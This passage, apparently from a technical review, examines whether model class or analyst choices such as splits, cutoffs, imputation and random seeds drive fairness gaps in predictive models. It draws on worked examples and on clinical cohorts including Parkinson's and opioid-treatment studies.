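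Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, tested how regularization affects bias in four model classes, using 5,000 synthetic college applicants. They divided the disadvantaged group's predicted admission rate by its actual rate in the data, so a value below 1 meant the model underestimated that rate. Stronger regularization made the underestimation worse in decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression. This complicates the case that model class changes the disparities, because a difference between two classes may only reflect how strongly the analyst regularized each one.

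When Chen and colleagues increased the training set for a random forest from 1,000 to 10,000 census records, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. Fitting a separate model to each sex removed the bias of a shared slope but raised error rates for both sexes, because each model was trained on fewer people.

### Missing values

Patients often lack some test results, and model classes handle missing results differently. Logistic regression needs a value for every predictor, so the analyst must first fill in (impute) any that are missing. A tree can instead send patients without a result down whichever branch predicts the outcome better, as the boosting package XGBoost does.

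Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021) worked out in *Fairness without Imputation* how filling in missing values can favour one group. Suppose a lab value averages 10 in group A and 14 in group B, with the same spread in both, and group A has 80% of the missing values. The best single replacement is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8. On average, this is 0.8 too high for group A and 3.2 too low for group B, and the error carries over into the model. Imputing separately by group would fix the averages, where law and ethics allow it. A tree that handles missing values directly needs no replacement, and it can also use the absence of a result as a predictor if doctors order the test mainly when they suspect disease. Adding a "not measured" indicator to a logistic regression can give some of the same benefit.

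Auditors can easily mistake the effect of how a model handles missing values for an effect of its functional form. *KAISEN* (2026), a design for clinical subgroup audits, compares logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. Its boosted trees have built-in support for missing values, which ordinary logistic regression and neural networks lack. If the trees showed smaller gaps between subgroups, that support could be the reason.

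### What broad comparisons found

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, trained more than 340,000 model configurations from 17 model classes on eight datasets. One dataset was a health survey of 175,745 people, used to predict diabetes. They used two protected attributes to split each dataset into four subgroups, and mainly measured accuracy in the subgroup where it was lowest. Tree ensembles matched or beat methods designed to protect that subgroup. Two of those methods scored higher, each on one dataset, but neither difference was statistically significant. Trees also took less computing time. Training 12,000 XGBoost configurations on the largest dataset took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 configurations of a robust neural network took 58 days on a graphics processor.

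This evidence about model class is less direct than it looks. The robust methods all used neural networks, so functional form and training objective varied together, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. The fairness methods used boosted trees as their base, so those comparisons were between trees and modified trees. Comparing trees with plain logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest margin) and ordinary neural networks isolates model class better. In that comparison, the most accurate trees did at least as well for the worst-off subgroup as the most accurate models of the other classes.

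Gardner and colleagues do not settle the cause but think it is probably good overall accuracy. Their data fit this explanation, with a median correlation of 0.87 between overall and worst-group accuracy across datasets and methods. Worst-group accuracy is also a poor measure of missed cases, because a model that flags nobody in a group with a base rate of 10% is 90% accurate but has a TPR of zero.

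Researchers still use worst-group accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many tables, and reports both worst-group accuracy and the mean accuracy across groups.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, compared model classes on disparities rather than accuracy. They removed values at a rate of 50% from the German credit, Adult income and COMPAS datasets, then either dropped the incomplete records or filled them in by one of three simple methods. They trained logistic regression, random forests, boosting and support vector machines without the protected attribute, tested them on complete records, and repeated the process 20 to 100 times. Random forests had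 the smallest disparities on average, followed by boosting, and logistic regression had the largest.

The choice of classifier had a significant effect in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and fairness measure. The method of handling missing values had a significant effect in 13, and the two choices interacted in five. Every model class received the same completed data, so the forests did not gain from any built-in handling of missing values. The p-values need some caution because they come from repeated splits of three datasets. They show that the ranking recurs across reshuffles of the same records, which is weaker evidence than recurrence in a new population.

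### Does a smaller gap come from the class?

A model can have a small gap because it is weak. If an analyst replaced a random third of a model's flagging decisions with coin tosses, every gap in flagging or error rates and the model's usefulness would shrink by a third on average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows something similar on US income data. Decision trees with only one or two levels treated groups more equally than deeper trees, and the inequality grew with complexity until it levelled off. A model can also have a small gap because it flags very few people, or nearly everyone.

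In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 patients, giving men a lower risk of hospital readmission than otherwise identical women. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 700 of the patients, with gender as an input. On the other 300, the parity gap was 0.174 for logistic regression and 0.071 for the forest. They conclude that the forest dilutes the influence of gender by spreading it over many trees.

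| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted women flagged (of 51) | 36 | 31 |
| Readmitted men flagged (of 60) | 27 | 32 |
| Other women flagged (of 81) | 16 | 24 |
| Other men flagged (of 108) | 10 | 26 |
| Total flagged (of 300) | 89 | 113 |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| TPR gap, women − men | 0.256 | 0.075 |

Both models find 63 of the 111 readmissions, but the forest produces 24 more false alarms. Its TPR gap is smaller because it finds five fewer women and five more men, which is weak evidence for a claim about model classes. Alu and colleagues also report the forest's gap as 0.055 elsewhere in the paper.

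The contrast is weaker over repeated splits. Over five folds, the mean parity gap was 0.226 for logistic regression (95% interval 0.094 to 0.357) and 0.176 for the forest (0.102 to 0.250). Logistic regression still had the larger gap, but the difference between the two model classes halved. Tuning the forest raised its accuracy to 70.7% and its TPR gap to 0.111, as one would expect if the gap had been small because the untuned forest was a weak model. Alu and colleagues stress that the TPR gap was statistically significant for logistic regression (p = 0.008) and not for the forest (p = 0.57), but comparing these p-values does not test whether the two gaps differ.

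The simulation also favoured logistic regression. An additive logistic rule generated the outcomes, so logistic regression had the correct form and the forest had no interactions to find. Even so, the logistic model's gap was probably too large. Alu and colleagues set the gender coefficient at −0.30, and the model learned −0.73. In five runs with different true coefficients, the learned coefficient was always more negative, by 0.28 to 0.43. The study therefore compared a logistic model that exaggerated the effect of gender with a forest that blurred it.

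In real clinical data, differences in the parity gap may also reflect how many patients each model flags. *FairSelect* (2026) predicted stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The parity gap was 0.032 for a random forest, 0.102 for a neural network and 0.154 for logistic regression, and all three were about 90% accurate. Their similar accuracy is weak evidence that the models are comparable, because the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.666 for the network to 0.824 for the forest. When an outcome is uncommon, a model that flags almost nobody can match the accuracy of a much better one. The logistic regression must have flagged at least 15.4% of some group to produce its gap, whereas a forest that flagged hardly anyone could produce a gap of 0.032.

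Two mortgage studies show that a random forest's fairness ranking can depend on the measure. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), random forests disadvantaged White applicants on some error measures, yet they refused more Black applicants than the other models did. In the New York data of Atif and Giudici, the forest had the largest equal opportunity difference of the four models but was the fairest by their own measure, which ranks people by prediction error. When they reduced the protected group's share of the sample, gradient boosting became the fairest by that measure.

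The fairer model class is sometimes also the more accurate one. In the study by Bhatti and colleagues, random forests and boosting were usually both the most accurate and the fairest classes, and only the German credit data showed a trade-off. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On three datasets, the difference in selection rates between White and non-White people was 0.060, 0.032 and 0.192 for random forests, against 0.098, 0.073 and 0.300 for logistic regression. The forests' accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower on the first dataset and 3.0 and 1.4 points higher on the others. Lower accuracy cannot explain the forests' smaller gaps, though overall selection rates still might.

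A fairer test compares models that flag about the same number of people. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compares two predictors of reoffending in this way, the COMPAS score and a count of prior offences. At the chosen cutoffs, COMPAS flagged 39% of 6,150 defendants and the count flagged 42%. Accuracy was 0.66 for COMPAS and 0.64 for the count, but the two disagreed on 32% of defendants.

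To find where the disagreement affected fairness, Chouldechova and G'Sell subtracted one model's racial gap from the other's:

Δ = [FPR(group 2) − FPR(group 1)] under model 2 − [FPR(group 2) − FPR(group 1)] under model 1

Only people whom the two models classify differently contribute to Δ. The procedure tests whether Δ varies with each characteristic, such as age or sex, and splits the population on the one with the strongest evidence of variation. It repeats this within each part until it finds no significant differences. It keeps the sign of each gap, so it also detects when the two models have equally large gaps in opposite directions.

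The procedure found seven subgroups, defined by sex, age and the seriousness of the charge. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large under COMPAS and close to zero under the count of prior offences, a difference that did not appear in the overall figures. COMPAS and the count use different inputs, so the result cannot be attributed to functional form. But the procedure requires only the two models' flags, the outcomes and people's characteristics, so a hospital could apply it to a logistic regression and boosted trees fitted to the same records.

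## The case that chance and analyst choices outweigh model class

Most of the studies described so far compared one or a few fitted models from each class. If an analyst refits a random forest with a new random seed or a new split of the records, its performance gap between patient groups will change, perhaps by as much as if the analyst had switched to logistic regression. On this view, many reported differences between classes reflect which models happened to be fitted rather than their class. This can happen because of model multiplicity, in which many models predict an outcome about equally well but disagree about individual patients, so their disparities can differ.

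### Why equal accuracy leaves room for different gaps

Accuracy depends on the total number of errors, regardless of which group they affect. In the first worked example, the model missed 40 of 200 sick patients in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. A second model that raised the same false alarms but missed 55 in A and 15 in B would be equally accurate. Its equal opportunity difference would be +0.125 instead of −0.10, so group A would be worse off instead of group B.

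Models can differ in this way because some predictions hardly matter for accuracy. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, worked out how much each one matters. Suppose the best possible classifier flags everyone whose true risk p is above 0.5. Reversing its decision for one patient raises the expected number of errors by

|2p − 1|

Reversing the decision for a patient with a risk of 0.05 adds 0.9 expected errors, but reversing it for a patient with a risk of 0.45 adds only 0.1. The model in the worked example flagged 24% of group A and 20.5% of group B. If group B has 35 unflagged patients with a risk of 0.45, flagging them all closes that gap and adds 3.5 expected errors among 2,000 patients, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

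Dai and colleagues applied this reasoning to German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health, a dataset of 184,308 records. They estimated each person's risk, then searched all possible sets of yes-or-no decisions for the one with the smallest gap in flagging rates for a given loss of accuracy. A loss of less than half a percentage point removed the gap entirely on the German and Heritage Health data, while the Adult data required slightly more than two points. They estimated risk with logistic regression and found no notable differences when they repeated the work with boosted trees. It seems that disparities can differ because of the people near the threshold, whichever model class is used to score them.

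These results overstate what an analyst would find in practice. The search covers every possible assignment of decisions to people, including many that no trained model would produce. Picking at random from the nearly optimal assignments was also far less effective than searching deliberately. On the German data, the fairest of 40 random draws would cut the gap by about 46% if accuracy were allowed to fall by two points, but on the Heritage Health data random draws achieved little.

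Individual decisions varied more than accuracy did. With the same two-point allowance, a typical near-optimal assignment reversed 12% of the best classifier's decisions on the German data, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health. On the German data, the assignment that equalized flagging rates reversed 11.6% of decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men, because women were the smaller group and each reversal changed their rate more.

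### What 61,440 pipelines showed

Multiplicity also arises from choices analysts make before and after fitting the model. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to deal with such choices after many of their field's findings failed to replicate. The analyst lists every plausible option at each step, reruns the study under every combination and reports the whole spread of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) brought the method to algorithmic fairness in *One Model Many Scores*.

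One study predicted which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of nine analyst decisions. These included whether to bin age and income, whether to use race and sex as predictors, how to split the data, which model to fit and where to set the cutoff. Across the combinations, the equalized odds difference by race ranged from 0 to 1, the full range of the measure, and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19).

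Simson and colleagues then divided the variance of that measure among the decisions.

| Decision or combination | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How the train-test split was stratified | 37.5% |
| Stratification combined with cutoff | 31.3% |
| Cutoff | 8.1% |
| Largest combination involving model type | 0.8% |

Stratifying a split means giving the training and test sets the same proportions of, for example, each race. This routine step and the cutoff together account for 77% of the variance. Model type appears among the ten largest effects only in six combinations with other decisions, which together explain about 4%. Five repetitions with other random seeds gave much the same ranking.

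This is the strongest evidence that analyst choices outweigh model class, but it has weaknesses. The four model types, all run with default settings, were logistic regression, elastic net (a penalized regression), random forest and gradient boosting. None was a neural network, and two were closely related. The range also includes useless models, some of which correctly identified no positive cases.

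The measure itself also inflates the spread. It is the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, the smallest of which makes up about 0.01% of the data. If each group contained ten people with the outcome and the model's true TPR were 0.3 in all of them, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 0.4 on average. Stratification may matter so much partly because it affects how many members of the tiny groups are in the test set.

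Simson and colleagues also kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared the nine groups separately or merged all the minorities into one, kept or dropped small groups, and used the full test set or only part of it, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. These options gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. Published gaps for a forest and a regression are therefore comparable only if both studies grouped and selected people in the same way.

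Few hospitals could run all 61,440 pipelines, but they don't need to, because a random 1% of them, about 600, reproduced the importance of the main decisions almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996).

### Spread within a class and between classes

A direct test of the chance view is to retrain each model class many times and compare the spread within classes to the differences between them. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* ran this test on three datasets: Adult (income), Folktables (employment in Alabama) and HMDA (mortgage approval in New York). For each dataset, the study drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models of each class on random splits of each sample. The previous section gave some of the average gaps in selection rates between White and non-White people, and the table adds boosted trees and the standard deviations over retrained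 models.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.098 (0.010) | 0.060 (0.013) | 0.109 (0.013) |
| Folktables | 0.073 (0.015) | 0.032 (0.014) | 0.063 (0.013) |
| HMDA | 0.300 (0.021) | 0.192 (0.052) | 0.194 (0.013) |

Chance does not outweigh model class in the comparison between logistic regression and random forests. On all three datasets, the difference between the two classes is larger than the spread within either. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen forest would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen logistic regression only about 1% of the time on Adult, 2% on Folktables and 3% on HMDA.

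Boosted trees are harder to rank. They have the largest average gap on Adult, but logistic regression has the largest on the other two datasets. An analyst who trained one model of each of these two classes would get the reverse of their average order about one time in four on Adult and nearly one time in three on Folktables. On HMDA, the difference between their average gaps is more than four times the spread expected in such pairs, so the order would almost never reverse. Boosted trees and forests are practically tied on that dataset.

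The size of the spread depends on the set-up. The study measured each model on the whole dataset, so these standard deviations include little of the test-set noise that a hospital with a few hundred cases would face. But 3,000 records is a small sample, and according to the study, larger ones should produce less variation. The forests were also unusually small, with only ten trees, each at most five levels deep. Those limits, rather than the model class, may explain part of their advantage.

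An analyst can also get a desired result by retraining a model many times and keeping the best version. The smallest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. An analyst who trained 100 boosted-tree models on Adult and kept the one with the smallest gap could expect a gap of about 0.076. That is well below the logistic regression average of 0.098, even though boosted trees have the larger gap on average. These models differ in their training split as well as their seed, so changing only the seed would reduce the gap less. Choosing the best of many seeds, as one Alzheimer's study did with 100, produces a model that is not typical of its class. If the choice relies on a small test set, the gap will also tend to be larger in new patients than in that test set.

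### Testing a difference between two classes

Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression and boosted trees to the same records and tests both on the 200 sick patients in group A and the 100 in group B. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged by both models | 152 | 66 |
| Flagged by logistic regression only | 8 | 4 |
| Flagged by boosted trees only | 10 | 12 |
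| TPR, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| TPR, boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The equal opportunity difference is −0.10 for logistic regression and −0.03 for boosted trees, but this improvement of 0.07 could be chance. Treating the two models' results as if they came from different patients gives a standard error of 0.073 for the improvement. A paired calculation, in which only the 34 patients whom the models classify differently count, reduces the standard error to 0.045, which is equivalent to testing about 2.7 times as many patients. Even with the paired calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.16.

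A bootstrap gives the same kind of interval without a formula, and it works for calibration measures too. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Drawing separately within each group keeps the group sizes fixed. The analyst then evaluates both models on that sample and subtracts one model's gap from the other's. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Drawing a separate sample for each model would lose the benefit of pairing.

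This interval describes only the two fitted models. To compare the classes, the analyst has to retrain both over many seeds and train-test splits, using the same split for both each time and the same rule for choosing thresholds and settings. The average difference estimates how much smaller one class's gaps are in general, while the share of runs in which the order reverses shows how far a hospital can rely on that difference when it trains a single model. With thousands of runs, even a tiny average difference will be statistically significant, although it may be useless for predicting which class will have the smaller gap in the next run. Repeated splits also reuse the same patients, so the usual standard error, which assumes independent runs, is too small.

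*KAISEN* used a paired analysis to compare two corrections applied to boosted trees. It simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, giving 48 runs, and evaluated each model before and after correction on the same held-out patients. All the data are synthetic, so the results show how audits behave but don't measure patient outcomes. Choosing a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average. Platt scaling, which refits the scores within each group to improve calibration, improved calibration in 33 runs. It reduced the equalized odds difference in 19 runs, increased it in 28 and left it unchanged in one. The average change was +0.009 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.024). A team that did only one run could therefore have concluded either that Platt scaling reduces the difference or that it increases it, depending on the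 disease and seed.

The random seed also mattered more than the disease when KAISEN tested a monitor that raises an alarm if the gap between insurance groups widens. At the middle of three alarm settings, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Tuning the alarm on one simulated population would therefore have been a misleading guide to its performance on the next.

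### The smallest gap an audit can detect

An audit that finds no significant difference may simply have had too few patients. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a gap in TPR, KAISEN uses

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

Here p is the base TPR and n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 100 such patients and a base TPR of 0.3, the result is 2.80 × √(0.42/100), or about 0.18. An audit of this size would usually miss a gap of 0.10, which is at the edge of Holistic AI's "fair area".

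The formula assumes that both groups have n patients with the outcome. If the other group is far larger, the detectable gap falls to about 0.13. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,300 patients with the outcome in each group. The formula applies to one model's gap between two patient groups. To compare two models' gaps, the analyst needs the paired standard error instead, which depends on how often the models disagree. In the example above, 2.80 × 0.045 gives about 0.12, so even a paired test could reliably detect only a large difference between the two model classes.

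KAISEN's table of detectable effects needs correcting. For 1,000 patients per group, it reports 15% power to detect a gap of 0.05 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.046. Both cannot be right, because a gap above the minimum detectable effect must have more than 80% power. The power figures fit the formula if p is 0.3 and about 14% of patients have the outcome. With those values, the minimum detectable effect for 1,000 patients per group is about 0.15. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power would then require about 9,400 patients per group, not the 8,000 that KAISEN suggests.

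The values KAISEN calculates for each patient characteristic follow the formula. The equalized odds difference in the table below is the average for boosted trees over 16 diseases.

| Characteristic | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Equalized odds difference | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 39 | 0.509 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
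| Race | 9 | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

Race has a larger measured gap than food security but is significant for fewer diseases, because its smallest group has few cases. Age is never significant, but its gap of 0.113 is far below what the audit could reliably detect, so the result does not show that the models treat age groups equally. For 12 of the 15 characteristics KAISEN tested, the measured gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. Many of these gaps were still significant, partly because the tests pooled patients from three simulated cohorts.

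Small groups also limit the comparison of model classes. On KAISEN's simulated diabetes data, the area under the ROC curve ranged only from 0.791 to 0.816 across the three model classes, with standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.015 over three seeds. KAISEN tested the significance of gaps only for the boosted trees, so it did not formally test whether the gaps differ between model classes. The size of the gap depended heavily on which characteristic was used to group patients. For the same boosted trees on the same task, the equalized odds difference was 0.544 between insurance groups and 0.032 between the sexes.

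Not every analyst choice has a large effect. KAISEN computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for 1,248 combinations of disease and patient group, first with bins of equal width and then with bins holding equal numbers of patients. The two versions ranked the groups almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96) and averaged 0.069 and 0.076, but in the worst case they differed by 0.069, as much as the lower average. Using the error in the worst bin instead of the average over bins made more difference. That error averaged 0.341 and ranked the patient characteristics quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.65). A difference in ECE of 0.01 between two model classes is therefore too small to interpret unless it persists with different bins.

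### A Parkinson's study with 251 participants

Clinical datasets are often much smaller than KAISEN's simulated cohorts. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases* (Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues, 2025) used data from 251 people who traced lines with a mouse and pressed keys on their own computers. Of these, 73 reported a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease and 26 suspected that they had it. The three best models, a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, are all tree ensembles, so the differences between them show how much results can vary within one model family.

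The table gives the equalized odds difference, with its standard deviation over resampled data in brackets.

| Characteristic | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.23 (0.22) | 0.28 (0.21) | 0.17 (0.21) |
| Race | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.15 (0.20) |
| Device | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.19 (0.27) |
| Dominant hand | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.06 (0.05) |

For sex, the three models differ by at most 0.11, but each standard deviation is about twice that. The random forest is the fairest model for race and device, and LightGBM is the fairest for sex and handedness, but the data are too noisy to say whether any of these rankings is real. There are exceptions on other measures, such as the ratio of TPRs between non-White and White participants, which was 0.99 for XGBoost and 1.03 for the other two models, with standard deviations of only 0.01 to 0.03. Large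 standard deviations also do not prove that the models are equally fair, because a paired comparison on the same participants might reveal a consistent difference that separate figures do not show.

Tumpa and colleagues calculated that 111 participants would be enough to estimate the area under the ROC curve to a given precision, but this calculation does not cover gaps between groups. Only 39 participants were women. Even if all of them had Parkinson's, the smallest detectable TPR gap between the sexes would be about 0.19 at a base TPR of 0.9.

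All three models flagged Windows users 0.48 to 0.58 times as often as Mac users, which Tumpa and colleagues interpret as device-related bias. A simpler explanation may be that a larger share of the Mac users had the disease. Putting the random forest's TPR, FPR and PPV into Chouldechova's equation implies that roughly 90% of Mac users in the resampled data had it, compared with 40% of Windows users. A perfect classifier would therefore flag Windows users about 0.44 times as often. The models probably agree on this disparity because it was already in the data. The smaller differences between the models are mostly too uncertain to attribute to the algorithms.

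## Do error-rate gaps hold across model classes in clinical cohorts?

The Parkinson's study had too few participants to separate one algorithm from another. The opioid study, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, has over a thousand times as many records and covers all three model classes. It uses 2015 to 2019 discharge records from US addiction-treatment facilities for 366,825 outpatient episodes in which adults who used opioids were to receive methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. About 84% of the episodes involved White patients and 16% Black patients.

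The models predict two outcomes from 25 facts recorded at admission, including race, ethnicity, age, employment, region and drug use. One is premature discontinuation (54% of episodes), meaning the patient dropped out, lost contact or failed to return from leave. The other is staying in treatment for more than 180 days (39%). For each outcome, the study fitted a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It held back 30% of the episodes for testing and averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

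### The racial gap in four models

The table shows results for premature discontinuation. AUC is the area under the ROC curve. The last three rows are calculated from the reported error rates and the base rates in the whole cohort.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| FPR, White patients | 35.5% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
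| FPR, Black patients | 65.1% | 53.7% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| FPR gap (points) | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| TPR gap (points) | 24.9 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Share of all episodes flagged | 51% | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| PPV, White patients | 64.5% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 66.5% |
| PPV, Black patients | 65.6% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 66.6% |

All four models flag Black patients more often, both among those who later drop out and among those who don't. The gaps therefore have the same direction in every model, and they are similar in size, with the largest FPR gap only 4.4 points above the smallest. Over the ten runs, the standard deviation of the gap was about one point for the two tree ensembles and four points for the network, so the network's gap is indistinguishable from the others. The difference between logistic regression and the random forest is probably not due to chance.

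That difference may still have little to do with functional form. Of the models, logistic regression flags the most episodes for discontinuation and has the largest racial gap, but for retention it flags the fewest (19%, against 20% to 22% for the others) and has the smallest gap. The retention gaps range from 13.5 to 15.0 points in FPR and from 20.8 to 23.5 points in TPR, again in the same direction in every model.

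The study interprets its results as showing that the models overestimate Black patients' likelihood of dropping out. The PPVs don't support this, because flagged Black patients dropped out about as often as flagged White patients under every model. For retention too, the two groups' PPVs differ by less than one point. As in the COMPAS dispute, the flags are about equally reliable for both groups, but the error rates are very unequal.

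Much of the FPR gap would exist even in a perfectly calibrated model. Black patients dropped out in 60% of episodes and White patients in 53%. This seven-point difference becomes a much larger gap in flagging because the models predict weakly. Most scores lie near the threshold, so a small shift in a group's scores moves many of its members across it. To estimate this effect, we assume that the scores are calibrated and that their log-odds are normally distributed both among patients who dropped out and among those who did not. With each group's base rate and AUC, and a threshold that reproduces the White FPR, the expected FPR gap is 18 to 26 points, depending on the model, which is at least two-thirds of the observed gap in each case.

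The outcome definition may also contribute to the FPR gap. The study codes an episode as negative if the facility expelled the patient or the patient was jailed or died. If a model predicts that a patient will drop out and the patient is jailed instead, the prediction counts as a false positive. If jailing or expulsion ended treatment more often for Black patients, some of the gap would come from this coding, and every model class would reproduce it.

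### Age gaps depend more on the model

The article's text reports an FPR gap between patients aged 55 and over and younger patients of 10.8 points for logistic regression, 8.7 for the random forest, 5.3 for boosted trees and 4.4 for the network. On these figures, switching from logistic regression to a network would more than halve the gap. But the gaps vary less across models when calculated from the detailed rates in the appendix. Pooling the two younger groups in proportion to their size gives gaps of 10.8, 10.7, 7.7 and 7.1 points, in the same order.

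The oldest group has the highest FPR under all four models, but the rest of the ordering differs between models. The tree ensembles have their lowest FPR among patients aged 18 to 24, whereas logistic regression and the network have theirs among patients aged 25 to 54. For logistic regression, the difference between those two groups is about four points, several times the spread over runs.

Model class changes the error-rate gap most when retention predictions are compared across age groups. Among patients aged 18 to 24 who stayed beyond 180 days, logistic regression identified 11%, the neural network 18%, the random forest 21% and boosted trees 22%. All four identified between 64% and 67% of the patients aged 55 and over who stayed that long. The TPR gap is therefore 56 percentage points for logistic regression and 43 for the random forest. With any of these models, a hospital planning long-term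 care would overlook most of the young patients who stay, but with logistic regression it would identify only about half as many of them as with either tree-based model.

### Removing the protected attribute

The appendix to *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* also gives results for models trained with one attribute removed at a time. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group FPR for premature discontinuation, in percentage points.

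| Attribute | Version | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Included | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| | Left out | 17.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Ethnicity | Included | 17.3 | 11.1 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| | Left out | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Age | Included | 11.2 | 13.1 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| | Left out | 23.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 21.2 |

Leaving out race cut the gap by about 40% to 60% and hardly changed the AUC. The remaining gap probably comes from features related to race. Among the patients whom boosted trees wrongly flagged, for example, 84% of Black patients were unemployed and 91% had used heroin, compared with 73% and 81% of White patients.

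Leaving out age instead widened the gap in every model. Older patients seem to share other characteristics with people who drop out, and including age had offset this by lowering their scores. The network had the smallest age gap when age was an input and the second largest when it was not. All four models now had their lowest FPR in the youngest group, whereas the ordering had previously differed between models.

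For retention, leaving out age reduced the FPR difference between the oldest patients and those aged 25 to 54 from 30–39 points to 14–16. Logistic regression went from the largest gap to the smallest, which suggests that its extra disparity came from giving age the same effect in every patient.

For each attribute and outcome, leaving the attribute out moved the gap in the same direction in all four model classes, but that direction has to be checked for each dataset. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) compared ways of handling race and found that a model without it still had worse false negative rates for minority patients than for White patients. Including race made those rates more equal. The opioid study also tested corrections designed to close the gaps, which worked better for some classes than for others.

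### The same models on newer records

The opioid study repeated its analysis on records from 2020 to 2023. The table gives the equalized odds difference in both periods, with the models in the order logistic regression (LR), random forest (RF), boosted trees (GB) and neural network (NN).

| Outcome and attribute | 2015–2019: LR | RF | GB | NN | 2020–2023: LR | RF | GB | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
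| Discontinuation, race | 0.297 | 0.253 | 0.268 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| Discontinuation, ethnicity | 0.190 | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.179 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Discontinuation, age | 0.144 | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Retention, race | 0.208 | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.212 | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.129 | 0.155 |
| Retention, ethnicity | 0.144 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
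| Retention, age | 0.562 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.413 | 0.466 | 0.460 |

The study describes the newer disparities as slightly smaller, which understates the change. The racial gap for discontinuation fell by 36% to 45%, or 10 to 13 points, depending on the model. Within either period, the gap differed by no more than about 4.5 points across the four model classes, so it depended far more on the years covered by the data than on the choice of algorithm.

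The verdicts follow the same pattern. With a cutoff of 0.1, all four classes agree in all twelve combinations of outcome, attribute and period. Moving to the newer data changes the verdict from fail to pass for three of the six outcome-attribute pairs. Some of the agreement is fragile. On the original data, the network's age gap for discontinuation was 0.114 with a standard deviation of 0.032, so a single training run could easily have passed.

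Some differences between classes recur. Logistic regression has the largest age gap for retention in both periods, by 8 to 13 points in the first and 15 to 20 in the second. It also has the largest ethnicity gap for both outcomes in both periods. The network's smaller age gap for discontinuation does not recur, and on the newer data its gap is the second-largest. A hospital that had picked the network for its small age gap would have relied on a result specific to the 2015–2019 data.

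### Other clinical cohorts

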